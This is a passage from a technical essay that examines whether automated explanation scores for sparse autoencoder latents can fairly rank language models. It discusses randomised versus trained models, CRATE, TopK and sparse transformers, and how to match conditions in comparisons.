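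|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Partly re-randomised | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Fully re-randomised | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Step 0 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each cell averages only eight latents, so the fuzzing columns are weak evidence at best. But in the later layers, all three randomised versions score higher than the trained one. The entropy difference there is much larger, with the trained model at 0.52 and the randomised models below 0.1.

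Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because the control's latents have high entropy but no describable pattern. The trained model differs in having some latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score. One in layer 20, which fires on parts of surnames such as Jolie and Bonham Carter, has an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. In the randomised models, latents that fire on more varied tokens generally score worse.

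A latent can also have low token entropy and still depend on something the model has learned. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports over a hundred latents in one SAE that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. A latent for "the" in mathematical text requires the model to have recognised mathematics, but its token entropy is as low as that of a latent for "vegetables" in a random network.

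### Why a random network can look sparse

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why SAEs work on randomised models. Text may already have a sparse structure that a random network preserves, or the random network may make its input look sparser.

The argument for preservation starts with a simple model of superposition. Suppose a long list of features $z$, most of them zero, combines into a shorter vector $x$ through a matrix $D$, with a little noise $\epsilon$. Multiplying $x$ by any weight matrix $W$ gives

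$$x = Dz + \epsilon, \qquad Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

The output is a combination of the same sparse features, but their directions are now the columns of $WD$ instead of $D$. An SAE learns the directions in either case, so it can do about as well on the output as on the input.

A real network also has nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested a small example. They packed three sparse features into two dimensions, where the data points form arms, and passed them through a random two-layer network with ReLU. The arms were still there afterwards, and fewer points lay between them than in the original data. This suggested that random networks might even amplify the structure.

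Heap and colleagues tested amplification in a larger experiment. Their data had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. For comparison, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse features. They passed both datasets through a random two-layer network and trained SAEs on the inputs and the outputs.

On the inputs, the SAEs needed far less activity to explain a given share of the variance in the structured data than in the noise. The difference was much smaller on the outputs. A random network can therefore produce outputs that are fairly easy to compress sparsely, almost regardless of its inputs.

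The third experiment used real word vectors from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector. These were easier to compress sparsely than matched noise, though the margin was smaller than for the artificial data. Passing the word vectors and the noise through a random network improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy for both.

Heap and colleagues don't decide between the two explanations, but in their control, which receives pure noise as input, the latents' explanation scores are at chance. Even if a network can make noise look sparse, the resulting latents don't correspond to anything a person could find in the text, because that requires each token to have a consistent vector. Amplification might improve a randomised model's reconstruction scores, but its explanation scores more likely come from preservation of token identity.

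The control's results also fit poorly with the idea that amplification explains reconstruction in general. If each layer made activations sparser, the control's reconstruction error should have fallen with depth, but it tended to rise. The comparison isn't exact, because the control's layers have trained weights and the toy networks had random ones.

### Tests that favour the trained model

Prompted by Heap and colleagues' work, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare SAEs trained on the final Pythia-1B with SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy. They report that the trained model generally scores significantly higher, with one exception.

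The size of the trained model's lead depends on the metric. In Karvonen and colleagues' paper, the trained model is well ahead on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal, but only slightly ahead on AutoInterp. Spurious correlation removal takes a classifier trained on biased examples, such as male professors and female nurses, and measures whether deleting a few gender-related latents makes the classifier better at telling the professions apart.

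AutoInterp also makes gaps look small, because ten of its 14 passages are random and easy to get right. If the trained model led by 0.02 only because the scorer recognised more of the four activating passages, its lead in balanced accuracy would be 0.035. The result is still closer to Heap and colleagues' finding than the general summary suggests, because AutoInterp is the benchmark's only explanation score.

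The exception is targeted probe perturbation, on which the random model scores higher. This metric trains a classifier for each concept, deletes the latents most relevant to one concept, and measures how much more accuracy that concept's classifier loses than the others do. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing models this way, because the random model's classifiers start from a much lower accuracy. For example, suppose deleting latents lowers the trained model's accuracy from 95% to 75% on the target concept and to 90% on the others, for a score of 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. A random model whose accuracy falls from 70% to 53% on the target and to 69% on the others scores 0.17 − 0.01 = 0.16, although its classifiers are less accurate both before and after the deletion.

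Bricken and colleagues tried randomisation in 2023 on a much smaller model, with a single layer and 512 neurons. They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix. Many of the randomised model's SAE latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on arbitrary-looking parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code, and Bricken and colleagues could not find sensible interpretations for them. They concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone does.

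Heap and colleagues say that the automated scores in Bricken and colleagues' study separated the trained and random models effectively, and they see a parallel with their own results on small models. But both studies found the same kinds of latents. Bricken and colleagues also found single-token latents in the random model, and an average score over all latents would have depended on how many of these there were.

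Heap and colleagues cite another contrary result from an earlier study, led by Karvonen, in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models of chess games than from random ones. They argue that chess differs from language because useful concepts in language tend to be rare, while a chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces, need not be rare.

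Perhaps more importantly, a latent in a chess model can't detect a fork from the current token alone, because a fork depends on where the other pieces stand, which the model has to work out from all the earlier moves. In text, by contrast, a scorer will accept a latent that detects only the word "fork" as perfectly interpretable.

### What could reconcile the results

The choice of metric explains much of the disagreement. The trained model scores clearly higher than the randomised one on tests that require more than recognising a token, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography or a position on a chessboard. Fuzzing and AutoInterp only require a latent to follow some pattern that can be described, so a randomised model can do well on them with latents that respond to single tokens.

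Model size also seems to matter, and Heap and colleagues suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents. A rough calculation shows why this could help randomised models. Suppose a randomised model's activation depended only on the current token, and each of 50,000 tokens activated its own set of 32 latents. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 entries, so its SAE has 262,144 latents. Each latent would respond to about six tokens on average:

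$$\frac{50{,}000 \times 32}{262{,}144} \approx 6$$

In Pythia-70M's SAE, which has 32,768 latents, the figure would be about 49. An explanation can list six words but not 49. Some explanations for the randomised Pythia-6.9B read like short lists of words, including one that names "core", "literature", "meals" and "fog".

However, the experiment with very small SAEs counts against this explanation. On Pythia-1B, an expansion factor of 2 with four active latents also gives about 49 tokens per latent, compared with 12 at the usual settings, yet the explanation scores hardly changed.

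The width of the activations could be responsible instead. Random vectors tend to be closer to right angles with each other in a wider space. If each of about 50,000 tokens had a random vector, the cosine similarity between a token's vector and the most similar other vector would typically be about 0.19 for vectors with 512 entries and 0.07 for vectors with 4,096. An SAE could then tell tokens apart more easily in a wider model, whatever the size of the SAE's dictionary. To test this, researchers would need random models that differ only in width.

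Explanation scores might also separate trained and random models better at a high L0. If a few latents are enough to identify the current token in a random model, any further active latents have to represent noise or traces of other tokens, which should be hard to describe. Heap and colleagues used at most 32 active latents, while SAEBench's main series of SAEs goes up to about 640.

### Whether the scores for random models are wrong

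One response to Heap and colleagues is that the scores are correct. A latent that fires on "vegetables" is interpretable in the ordinary sense, because anyone who reads its description can predict when it fires. Heap and colleagues accept much of this. They note that a random network still performs a basic computation, such as passing on the sparse structure of its input, and that SAEs might be interpreting that computation faithfully. On this view, a high score does not show that the latents reflect something learned.

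The other possibility is that the scorer did well without using the explanations, by following the cues Chen found in the position and number of marked tokens. The control makes this unlikely to explain the whole result. The control's latents went through the same pipeline and, in the examples given, also fire on only a few tokens per passage, so a scorer that relied on those cues should have scored above chance on them.

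The control can't rule out every cue. If the scorer reads several passages together and the same word is marked in most of them, it could guess that these are the activating ones, regardless of the explanation. This cue would be available for single-token latents but not for the control's latents, which don't activate mainly on any one token.

A few high scores look suspicious because the explanation doesn't match what the latent fires on in the example passages. In the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9B, a latent in layer 16 fires on "cou", as in "couple", in all five example passages, but its explanation, which scores 0.95, is about polite expressions of gratitude. In the partly re-randomised version, a latent fires on "unt" in words like "undaunted" and "haunted", but its explanation, which scores 0.93, is that it detects "ol". The first latent may also fire on thanks in other passages, and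 the second on "ol". If they don't, something other than the explanation produced these scores. Scoring shuffled explanations, as Chen did, would show how often this happens.

Fuzzing scores didn't distinguish trained models from randomised ones. If the scores are right, a model can score highly without having learned anything. If some are wrong, the errors are probably more common for latents that detect single tokens, which favours the random model.

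### What this means for two trained models

SAEs are not needed to tell trained models from random ones, and a score that fails at this could still rank trained models correctly. However, Heap and colleagues' results suggest a reason to doubt that it would. Training replaces some latents for single tokens with latents for more complex patterns, which are harder to describe. The model then represents more that is worth explaining, but each explanation is less likely to score well, so the average score can stay the same.

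In layer 28 of the trained Pythia-6.9B, one latent fires on fragments of the name Procter & Gamble or its abbreviation in all five example passages. Most people would recognise the company, and linking the fragments to it takes knowledge that a random network doesn't have. But the explainer described the latent as firing on short sequences of characters that look like pieces of words. The latent scored 0.71, compared with 0.96 for the random network's latent for "vegetables".

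Two trained models can differ in the same way if one stays closer to its input tokens. Suppose 60% of model A's latents detect single tokens, compared with 30% of model B's, and these score 0.93 in both models. The remaining latents score 0.80 in A and 0.84 in B. The averages are then

$$A:\; 0.6 \times 0.93 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.878$$

$$B:\; 0.3 \times 0.93 + 0.7 \times 0.84 = 0.867$$

A has the higher average score, even though B's single-token latents are just as good as A's and its complex latents are easier to describe. B would be more useful to someone who wanted to understand what the models had learned.

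Many ordinary differences between models could have this effect. A model with less training might keep more of its latents tied to single tokens. A layer closer to the input might do the same, so it is risky to compare layer 8 of a 12-layer model with layer 8 of a 32-layer one. Training changes that make a model rely less on context could also raise its explanation scores, and a researcher might report this as a gain in interpretability.

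Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing trained models with randomised ones, and also measuring how abstract the latents are. Subtracting a randomised copy's score from each model's score would not be enough, because the trained model's latents are not simply the random model's latents with something added. In the later layers of Pythia-6.9B, the difference might even be negative.

Bricken and colleagues suggest a different kind of evidence, based on a latent's effect on the model's output. An SAE is trained on the activations at one point in the model, not on what later layers do with them. If a latent's effect on the output matches the text that activates it, the match can't come from the text alone. They gave the language model Claude explanations of latents from their trained one-layer model and asked it which tokens each latent makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the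 time, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. In a fully randomised model, nothing connects the tokens that activate a latent with the tokens it promotes, so even a perfect explanation of what activates the latent should leave the score at 50%.

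## Rankings of differently trained models that have been published

Researchers have published several rankings of trained language models, most of which score the models' own neurons instead of SAE latents. A neuron is one entry of a vector that the model computes, usually in the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, so researchers don't need to train a second network to get it. Scoring neurons satisfies the fourth premise, because a neuron belongs to the subject model, but it also changes what the score measures.

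Suppose two models each represent the concepts "French" and "food" with two neurons. Model A has a separate neuron for each concept. In model B, the first neuron encodes French plus food, and the second encodes French minus food. Adding B's neurons gives French and subtracting them gives food, so later layers can use both concepts as easily in B as in A. But each of B's neurons responds to two unrelated concepts, so A would score much higher when an explainer is applied to one neuron at a time. An SAE could still find the same two latents in both models.

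Neuron scores are therefore higher for a model whose concepts lie along single neurons. This alignment helps anyone who wants to interpret the model without an SAE, but a model with low scores may still have concepts that are just as clear along directions that combine several neurons.

### Model size and better directions in GPT-2

The 2023 work by Bills and colleagues on GPT-2's neurons already compared models. In its summary, OpenAI reports that the method works poorly for larger models, and that training models with different activation functions, which turn a neuron's total input into its output, improved the scores. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the work, write that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows.

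OpenAI suggests that larger models may score worse because later layers are harder to explain. If so, depth alone could lower a model's average score. Suppose that in every model the first layer scores 0.30 and each layer after it scores 0.005 less than the one before. A 12-layer model then averages about 0.27 and a 48-layer model about 0.18, although their first 12 layers score the same.

An experiment on a single layer of GPT-2 gives another reason for caution. Bills and colleagues looked for directions in the layer's activations that were easier to explain than its neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

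1. Write an explanation of the current direction and have the scorer predict the activations from it.
2. Keep those predictions fixed and adjust the direction so that its real activations correlate better with them.

The second step is close to ordinary linear regression. If $x$ is the activation, $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix and $\hat s$ the fixed predictions, the best direction is

$$w^* \propto \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat s)$$

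In layer 10, these directions had an average top-and-random simulation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the neurons of the same model.

The search that produced the 0.718 was designed to raise the score and could end up with whichever directions were easiest to explain, so the figure doesn't describe the whole layer. But it does show that a layer with low neuron scores can still contain directions that are very easy to describe. The fall in scores with model size could therefore mean that larger models' concepts are harder to describe, or only that those concepts line up less well with neurons. Paulo and colleagues' ranking of Gemma and Llama reversed between neurons and latents, so the distinction can matter in practice.

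Over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI describes most of these neurons as "not very interesting".

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test available, called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\hat a}(x),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\bar a}(x),\, m(x))\big]}$$

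Here $m(x)$ is the model's normal output on text $x$, $m_{\hat a}(x)$ is the output with the predicted activations, and $m_{\bar a}(x)$ is the output with the neuron's average activation at every token. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy in GPT-2. The later rankings rely on correlation or similar tests, but correlation may be a worse proxy for models with different architectures.

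### CRATE against GPT-2

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, compared GPT-2 with CRATE, an architecture that has sparse coding built in. CRATE replaces the feed-forward block with two steps of a classical method for finding sparse codes:

$$A_k = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(A_{k-1} - \eta\, D^{\top}(D A_{k-1} - z) - \eta\lambda\big), \qquad A_0 = 0$$

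The block receives a vector $z$ and approximates it using the columns of $D$. The term $D A_{k-1} - z$ is the current reconstruction error. Each step reduces this error, subtracts a small constant from every entry of the code, and sets negative entries to zero. The entries of the final code $A_2$ are CRATE's neurons, and the block outputs $D A_2$. In effect, each layer contains a small SAE trained along with the rest of the model.

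Bai and Ma trained both architectures at five depths on the same text, with the same width and the same number of neurons per layer. They scored neurons by simulation, with Mistral 7B as the explainer and Llama 2 7B as the scorer, on three kinds of test set. One is the usual top-and-random set, and another has only random passages. The third follows Bricken and colleagues and uses very short passages from the whole range of activation strengths. These are the average correlations:

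| Layers | Top-and-random, CRATE | Top-and-random, GPT-2 | Random only, CRATE | Random only, GPT-2 | Short passages, CRATE | Short passages, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.142 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.114 | 0.102 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.112 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.104 | 0.085 |
| 12 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.027 | 0.089 | 0.087 |

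CRATE scores higher than GPT-2 on every test with two or more layers, and its scores vary less from layer to layer. With a single layer, GPT-2 leads on every test. At 12 layers, CRATE leads by only 0.005 and 0.002 on two of the three tests. All of these correlations are very low, so most neurons in either model don't have an explanation that works.

The choice of scorer affects some of the gaps. Bai and Ma repeated the top-and-random test with a much larger scorer, Llama 2 70B, and say that this doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the six-layer models, but for the two-layer models CRATE's lead over GPT-2 shrinks from 0.034 to less than 0.002, because the larger scorer raises GPT-2's scores and slightly lowers CRATE's.

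CRATE's clearest lead at 12 layers is on random passages, where the neurons' firing rate may affect the scores. Bai and Ma found that CRATE's activations are denser than GPT-2's, although CRATE was designed to be sparse. They explain that a CRATE neuron is part of the layer's full representation, while a GPT-2 neuron belongs to an update that the block adds to the residual stream. A neuron that fires rarely has fewer activations in five random passages, and some GPT-2 neurons have none, which leaves the correlation undefined. The two architectures' neurons are thus different kinds of units, and the random test gives less information about GPT-2's.

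CRATE is also a weaker language model than GPT-2. With three layers, its loss on the Pile is 3.46, while GPT-2's is 3.23 with only two. Bai and Ma argue that weaker performance doesn't explain CRATE's higher scores, because a half-trained CRATE scored lower than the finished one. That comparison shows that a higher loss doesn't always raise the score, but it leaves open how a GPT-2 with CRATE's loss would score.

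The most informative results are in an appendix. Bai and Ma trained SAEs on both architectures at the three smallest sizes and scored the latents with the same pipeline. On the top-and-random test, the averages are:

| Layers | Neurons, CRATE | Neurons, GPT-2 | Latents, CRATE | Latents, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.042 | 0.065 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.064 |

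With SAE latents, the large gaps between the architectures almost disappear, as does GPT-2's lead in the one-layer case. SAE latents do much better on short passages, where the improvements Bai and Ma report imply an average of about 0.17 for both architectures.

SAEs improved CRATE's scores less than GPT-2's, and on the top-and-random test they lowered CRATE's average. Bai and Ma conclude from this that CRATE's representations were already closer to optimal. But if SAEs find about equally describable latents in both models, a simpler explanation is that the models have similarly clear concepts and CRATE aligns more of them with its neurons. CRATE would then be easier to interpret than GPT-2 only without an SAE.

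### Sparse residual streams and entropy

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, put the sparsity in the residual stream. In every layer except the last two, the model keeps only the 64 largest entries of its hidden state and sets the rest to zero. Early in training, the model also keeps a share $\alpha$ of the other entries, which falls steadily to zero:

$$y = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\big(f(x) \odot \mathbf{1}_{\{x \ge \tau_k(x)\}}\big)$$

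Here $f$ is an ordinary activation function, and $\tau_k(x)$ is the $k$-th largest entry of $x$, with $k = 64$. Each entry of the hidden state is then analogous to a latent in a TopK SAE.

Takahashi and colleagues give a good reason for building sparse units into the model. If an SAE has no latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, researchers can't tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the language model doesn't represent it. Built-in units avoid this ambiguity because there is no separate autoencoder. Researchers can also follow the same unit through training, whereas SAEs trained on two checkpoints may learn different latents. In one 24-layer model, unit 894 began responding to the word "work" in the lower layers early in training, and later did so in nearly all layers.

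The comparison uses two entropies instead of explanation scores. The first is token entropy, which Heap and colleagues also used. In the ordinary models it was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers and 8 to 9 near the output, while in the TopK models it was 6 to 7 throughout the sparse layers. If these values use natural logarithms, an entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to a unit that responds equally to 400 to 1,100 different tokens. That is far fewer than the 11,000 or more for the ordinary models' first layers, but probably too many for the unit to represent a single concept.

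Low token entropy is also a doubtful sign of interpretability, because by that measure Heap and colleagues' randomised models would be more interpretable than the later layers of the trained model.

The second measure, semantic entropy, is based on the tokens that activate a unit most strongly. It is the entropy of the similarities between every pair of their embeddings, sorted into 1,000 bins. Takahashi and colleagues take a low value to mean that the tokens are related in meaning. TopK models scored 3.0 to 3.7, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for ordinary models.

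However, this entropy is low whenever the similarities are alike, so a unit that responds to many unrelated words could get a low value because their similarities are all close to zero. The entropy also depends on the number of tokens. Four tokens form six pairs, and each token's similarity to itself adds one more value, so there are at most seven different values and the entropy can't exceed $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8. A model whose units respond strongly to fewer tokens would tend to score better on both measures even if the tokens had nothing in common.

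Takahashi and colleagues also tested whether single units affect the output. They added a constant to one unit while the model continued "Once upon a time". Strengthening the "work" unit produced a text about engines and a challenging project, and strengthening a unit for numbers produced mostly number words. These examples show that the units have effects related to their labels. They can't be used to rank the architectures, because steering a dense model along a well-chosen direction might work just as well.

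The sparse models perform considerably worse. At a width of 2,048, the TopK model with 24 layers had a validation perplexity of 11.63 (lower is better), compared with 11.22 for an ordinary model with only eight layers. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions where guessing gets about 25%, accuracy fell from 64% to 33%. These results appear to contradict Takahashi and colleagues' statement that the sparsity "does not materially degrade" performance. The sixth premise, equal conditions, is therefore weak here. The first is also weak, because neither entropy measures whether anyone can describe a unit.

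### A sparse model with matched controls

*Sparse Transformer* is the best controlled of these comparisons. Its models have five layers and were trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the main sparse model, each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons and keeps only the eight most active on each token, so an average neuron fires on about one token in a thousand.

The earlier figures, 0.866 (95% interval 0.82 to 0.91) for the sparse model and 0.605 (0.55 to 0.65) for the dense model with the same loss, come from 100 neurons per model. The interval for the dense model of the same width is 0.61 to 0.72. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron and then classified ten examples on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was silent. The paper reports 0.866 as a 43% improvement on 0.605, but guessing gives 0.5, and the sparse model's margin above 0.5 is about three and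 a half times that of the dense model with the same loss.

Every model used the same random seed, so these intervals include variation from the choice of neurons but not from differences between training runs. A different seed might change the scores somewhat, but it seems unlikely to remove a gap of 0.2.

A bigger question is whether neurons score well simply because they fire rarely. A low firing rate doesn't change the chance level, because the test has equal numbers of active and silent examples, but it can change which examples count as active. For example, a dense neuron might have an activation of 8 on the 1% of passages about loud noises and a weak activation of 0.5 on half of all other passages. If the test samples active examples in proportion to their strength, only about a quarter of them are about loud noises. A perfect description of the strong response then has a balanced accuracy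 of about 0.62, but it scores 1 if a TopK gate sets the weak activations to zero.

Part of the sparse model's advantage could therefore come from the gate rather than from specialisation during training, but that part would still reflect a real difference between the models. A dense neuron's weak activations reach later layers, where many of them together may matter, and a description of the neuron's strong response leaves them out. In the sparse model, later layers never receive these weak activations.

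Other evidence suggests that rare firing alone is not enough for a high score. Paulo and colleagues got low scores both for the most active neurons in Gemma and Llama and for an untrained TopK SAE, whose latents also fire rarely. They used much larger models and more varied text, so the result may not apply to TinyStories. The most direct test would be to apply the TopK gate to the width-matched dense model only during scoring. If its neurons still scored around 0.67, the advantage would have to come from training with the gate.

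Neurons that fire on single words could also have raised the average, as single-word latents may have in random networks. Some neurons in the first layer fire on words such as "for" and "something". Other neurons respond to more than single words, including one in the third layer that fires at the moral lesson at the end of a story. The paper shows 20 randomly chosen neurons, each of which responds to a recognisable concept.

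### What happens to the concepts in a dense model

*Sparse Transformer* also shows why the dense models' low scores don't mean that their concepts are unclear. In a separate experiment, a dense layer with 1,024 neurons learned to imitate one of the sparse model's layers, which has 8,192 neurons. Its error was only about 8%, so it must have preserved most of what the sparse neurons compute.

In the dense layer, however, each concept is spread over several neurons. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the related activity. Conversely, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of one dense neuron. One dense neuron combined verbs after "they", body parts after "own", time expressions after "upon", and "again" or "in" after "together". An explainer would probably fail to describe this neuron, although all four patterns are simple.

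An SAE might recover such patterns from a dense layer, but it could also miss many of them. The sparse model is an unusually favourable test because each layer's output is a sum of eight vectors from a known list of 8,192. An SAE with the same number of latents and sparsity reconstructed one layer's output with an error of only 3.8%, but the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest SAE direction was 0.465. The best match among 8,192 random directions would be about 0.24.

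A transcoder did better, with its output directions reaching an average similarity of 0.709. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but predicts a layer's output from the layer's *input*, so it has to learn what the layer does and not just how to compress the output. It also did better in every variation of the test, which used other sparsity levels and activation functions.

Neither neuron scores nor SAE latent scores are a neutral way to compare the sparse and dense models. Neuron scores favour the sparse model because it was designed to keep concepts on separate neurons. SAE scores could capture concepts that the dense model represents in other directions, but they would depend on how many of those concepts the SAE recovers.

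### Training a model to suit the autoencoder

*Sparse Transformer* changes the model and then scores it with a test that played no part in training. *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, a post about a small GPT-2 trained on Shakespeare, takes a different approach. It adds the SAE's own training loss to that of the language model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \beta \sum_{\ell} \big(E_\ell + \lambda \|h_\ell\|_1\big)$$

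$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $h_\ell$ is the SAE's code at position $\ell$ in the model, and $E_\ell$ is the reconstruction error, scaled by the size of the activations. Without this scaling, the model could reduce the error just by making its activations smaller. SAEs before and after each of the four blocks train together with the model, which learns to produce activations that the SAEs can reconstruct from few latents.

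The post compares ten pairs of models, trained with and without the extra term. On most layers, SAEs caused a smaller increase in loss at a given L0 when the model had been trained with the term. Results on layer 3 were less consistent and sometimes worse with the term. The models' ordinary losses were about equal, though slightly lower with it, perhaps because it reduced overfitting on a small text.

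This comparison used new SAEs, trained after the language models were finished. The original SAEs had developed together with the model, so the two might have worked only with each other. The new SAEs show that the model's activations themselves had changed.

They don't remove the circularity, though. The extra term rewards the model for activations that SAEs can rebuild easily, which is also what the test measures. A better result shows that the training worked but doesn't establish that anyone can understand the model better. The post acknowledges this and says that a model could improve its SAE results by combining several features into one latent. It reports seeing no sign of this when working with the latents, but gives no measurements.

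The result could also improve if the model's activations had a lower effective dimensionality. This is a particular concern because the activations have only 64 entries, so an SAE with two latents per entry could copy an activation exactly using 64 active latents. The main comparison uses an L0 of around 50. At that L0, the frontier measures how many dimensions the model uses as much as how sparse its concepts are.

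An independent test would have to measure something the extra loss term doesn't directly reward. For example, people or language models could describe latents from both kinds of model without knowing which model they came from, then use the descriptions to predict new activations. If the model trained with the extra term had combined unrelated features, its descriptions should get worse even as the frontier improved. Another test would be to edit latents, since editing a latent that combines two concepts changes both. A gain on either test would be much better evidence for the claim in the post's title than a gain on the frontier.

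### When the scores stay the same

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, also trained a language model and an SAE to fit each other, but found no clear difference in explanation scores. They started with Gemma 2 2B and an SAE with 65,536 latents, 20 of them active at a time, and trained the SAE with a penalty on overlapping decoder directions. Then they inserted it into the middle of the model, froze its decoder, and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematical problems. All information passes through the SAE, so here the latents are part of the subject model.

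The penalty was meant to make interventions more precise. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are the directions of two latents, each of length 1, adding an amount $\delta$ along $f_j$ also moves the activation by $\delta\langle f_j, f_k\rangle$ along $f_k$. The total disturbance of other latents grows with

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \ne j} \langle f_k, f_j\rangle^2$$

With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between the two directions, adding 200 along one also adds 60 along the other.

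Miller and colleagues compared four versions of the model, one without the penalty and three with increasingly strong penalties. Llama 3.1 8B wrote short explanations of the latents and then chose which of five passages best matched each explanation. It was right between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the differences between the versions were not significant. The test used 300 explanations per version, so it would probably have missed a difference of less than about eight percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B is also a weak judge, as it was in the intruder test.

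An intervention test did find a difference. Miller and colleagues identified 12 latents for male first names and swapped one name for another while the model solved word problems, in 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strongest penalty, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The share of correct solutions hardly changed. The combinations reuse the same 12 names and 30 problems, so they provide much less independent evidence than 3,960 separate tests would, but Miller and colleagues also swapped animals and places and repeated the test on Llama 3.2 1B.

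Results for how much the rest of the answer changed were less consistent. Compared with using no penalty, it changed slightly less with the strongest penalty and more with the two weaker ones.

Explanation scores may not reflect the improvement because the penalty acts on the decoder directions, which these scores don't measure, as Chanin's shuffling experiment showed. The four versions could therefore differ in how precisely someone can edit them, even though their explanation scores are equal.

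## What a fair comparison of two models would need

Most of the published rankings did not meet the sixth premise, equal conditions. Researchers can meet it more easily when they train both models themselves. For example, they could train two 12-layer models with the dimensions of GPT-2 small, using the same text and tokenizer. They would train Model A only to predict the next token, and Model B with the same loss plus a penalty for having many active neurons.

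This setup avoids several problems. Both models have activations with 768 entries, so equal dictionary sizes mean equal expansion factors. Both have twelve layers, so the researchers can compare the same layer in each. Added loss in nats per token also has the same unit for both models. The researchers still have to choose the SAE settings at which to compare them.

### What to hold equal

Researchers could match the SAEs on L0, explained variance, added loss or dictionary size, and could match models A and B on their own loss. They usually can't match all of these at once. For example, SAEs with the same dictionary size and L0 will probably add different amounts of loss to A and B.

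The explanation scores that Braun and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small show how much this choice matters. They compared SAEs trained with the local and downstream objectives described earlier. The gap in the table is the downstream SAE's average simulation score minus the local one's, with a 95% interval.

| Layer | Matched on | L0, local | L0, downstream | Added loss, local | Added loss, downstream | Gap in score |
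|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Added loss | 73.5 | 36.2 | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| 2 | L0 | 18.4 | 17.9 | 0.101 | 0.039 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| 6 | Added loss | 69.4 | 36.8 | 0.144 | 0.124 | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| 6 | L0 | 42.8 | 36.8 | 0.228 | 0.124 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) |
| 10 | Added loss | 162.7 | 70.2 | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |
| 10 | L0 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 0.202 | 0.144 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

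At layers 2 and 6, the downstream SAE scores better than the local SAE when their added loss is similar, and about the same when their L0 is similar. At layer 6, Braun and colleagues used the same downstream SAE in both comparisons, so the result changed only because they used a different local SAE. At layer 10, they also kept the downstream SAE and switched to a local one with less than half the L0, but the gap in scores hardly changed. So no fixed correction for L0 would work at every layer.

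The same thing could happen with two subject models. If B needs fewer active latents than A to keep the same predictive performance, B may score higher than A at equal added loss but tie with it at equal L0. The tie would be misleading on its own. In the layer 6 comparison at similar L0, for example, the two SAEs have equal scores, but the local one adds nearly twice as much loss. The downstream SAE's advantage shows up as a higher score when added loss is held equal and as less added loss when L0 is held equal.

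It therefore seems best to report L0, added loss and explanation score together, over a range of settings. If model B is at least as good as model A on all three, the ranking doesn't depend on which measure the SAEs are matched on. If B has better explanation scores but its SAEs add more loss, the ranking depends on how much added loss is acceptable for a clearer description, which the data can't determine.

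Explained variance is a worse quantity to match here, because B's penalty could change how the variance of its activations is distributed. The penalty will probably also make B predict text somewhat less well than A. Stopping A's training early would equalise the models' own losses, but a less trained A might keep more latents tied to single tokens. The researchers could therefore compare B with both the finished A and an earlier checkpoint of A, much as *Sparse Transformer* used two dense controls.

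### How large a gap has to be

Suppose the researchers score 100 latents per model, and the scores of single latents have a standard deviation of 0.15. This is a little more than the 0.11 for Heap and colleagues' fuzzing scores on Pythia-6.9B. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

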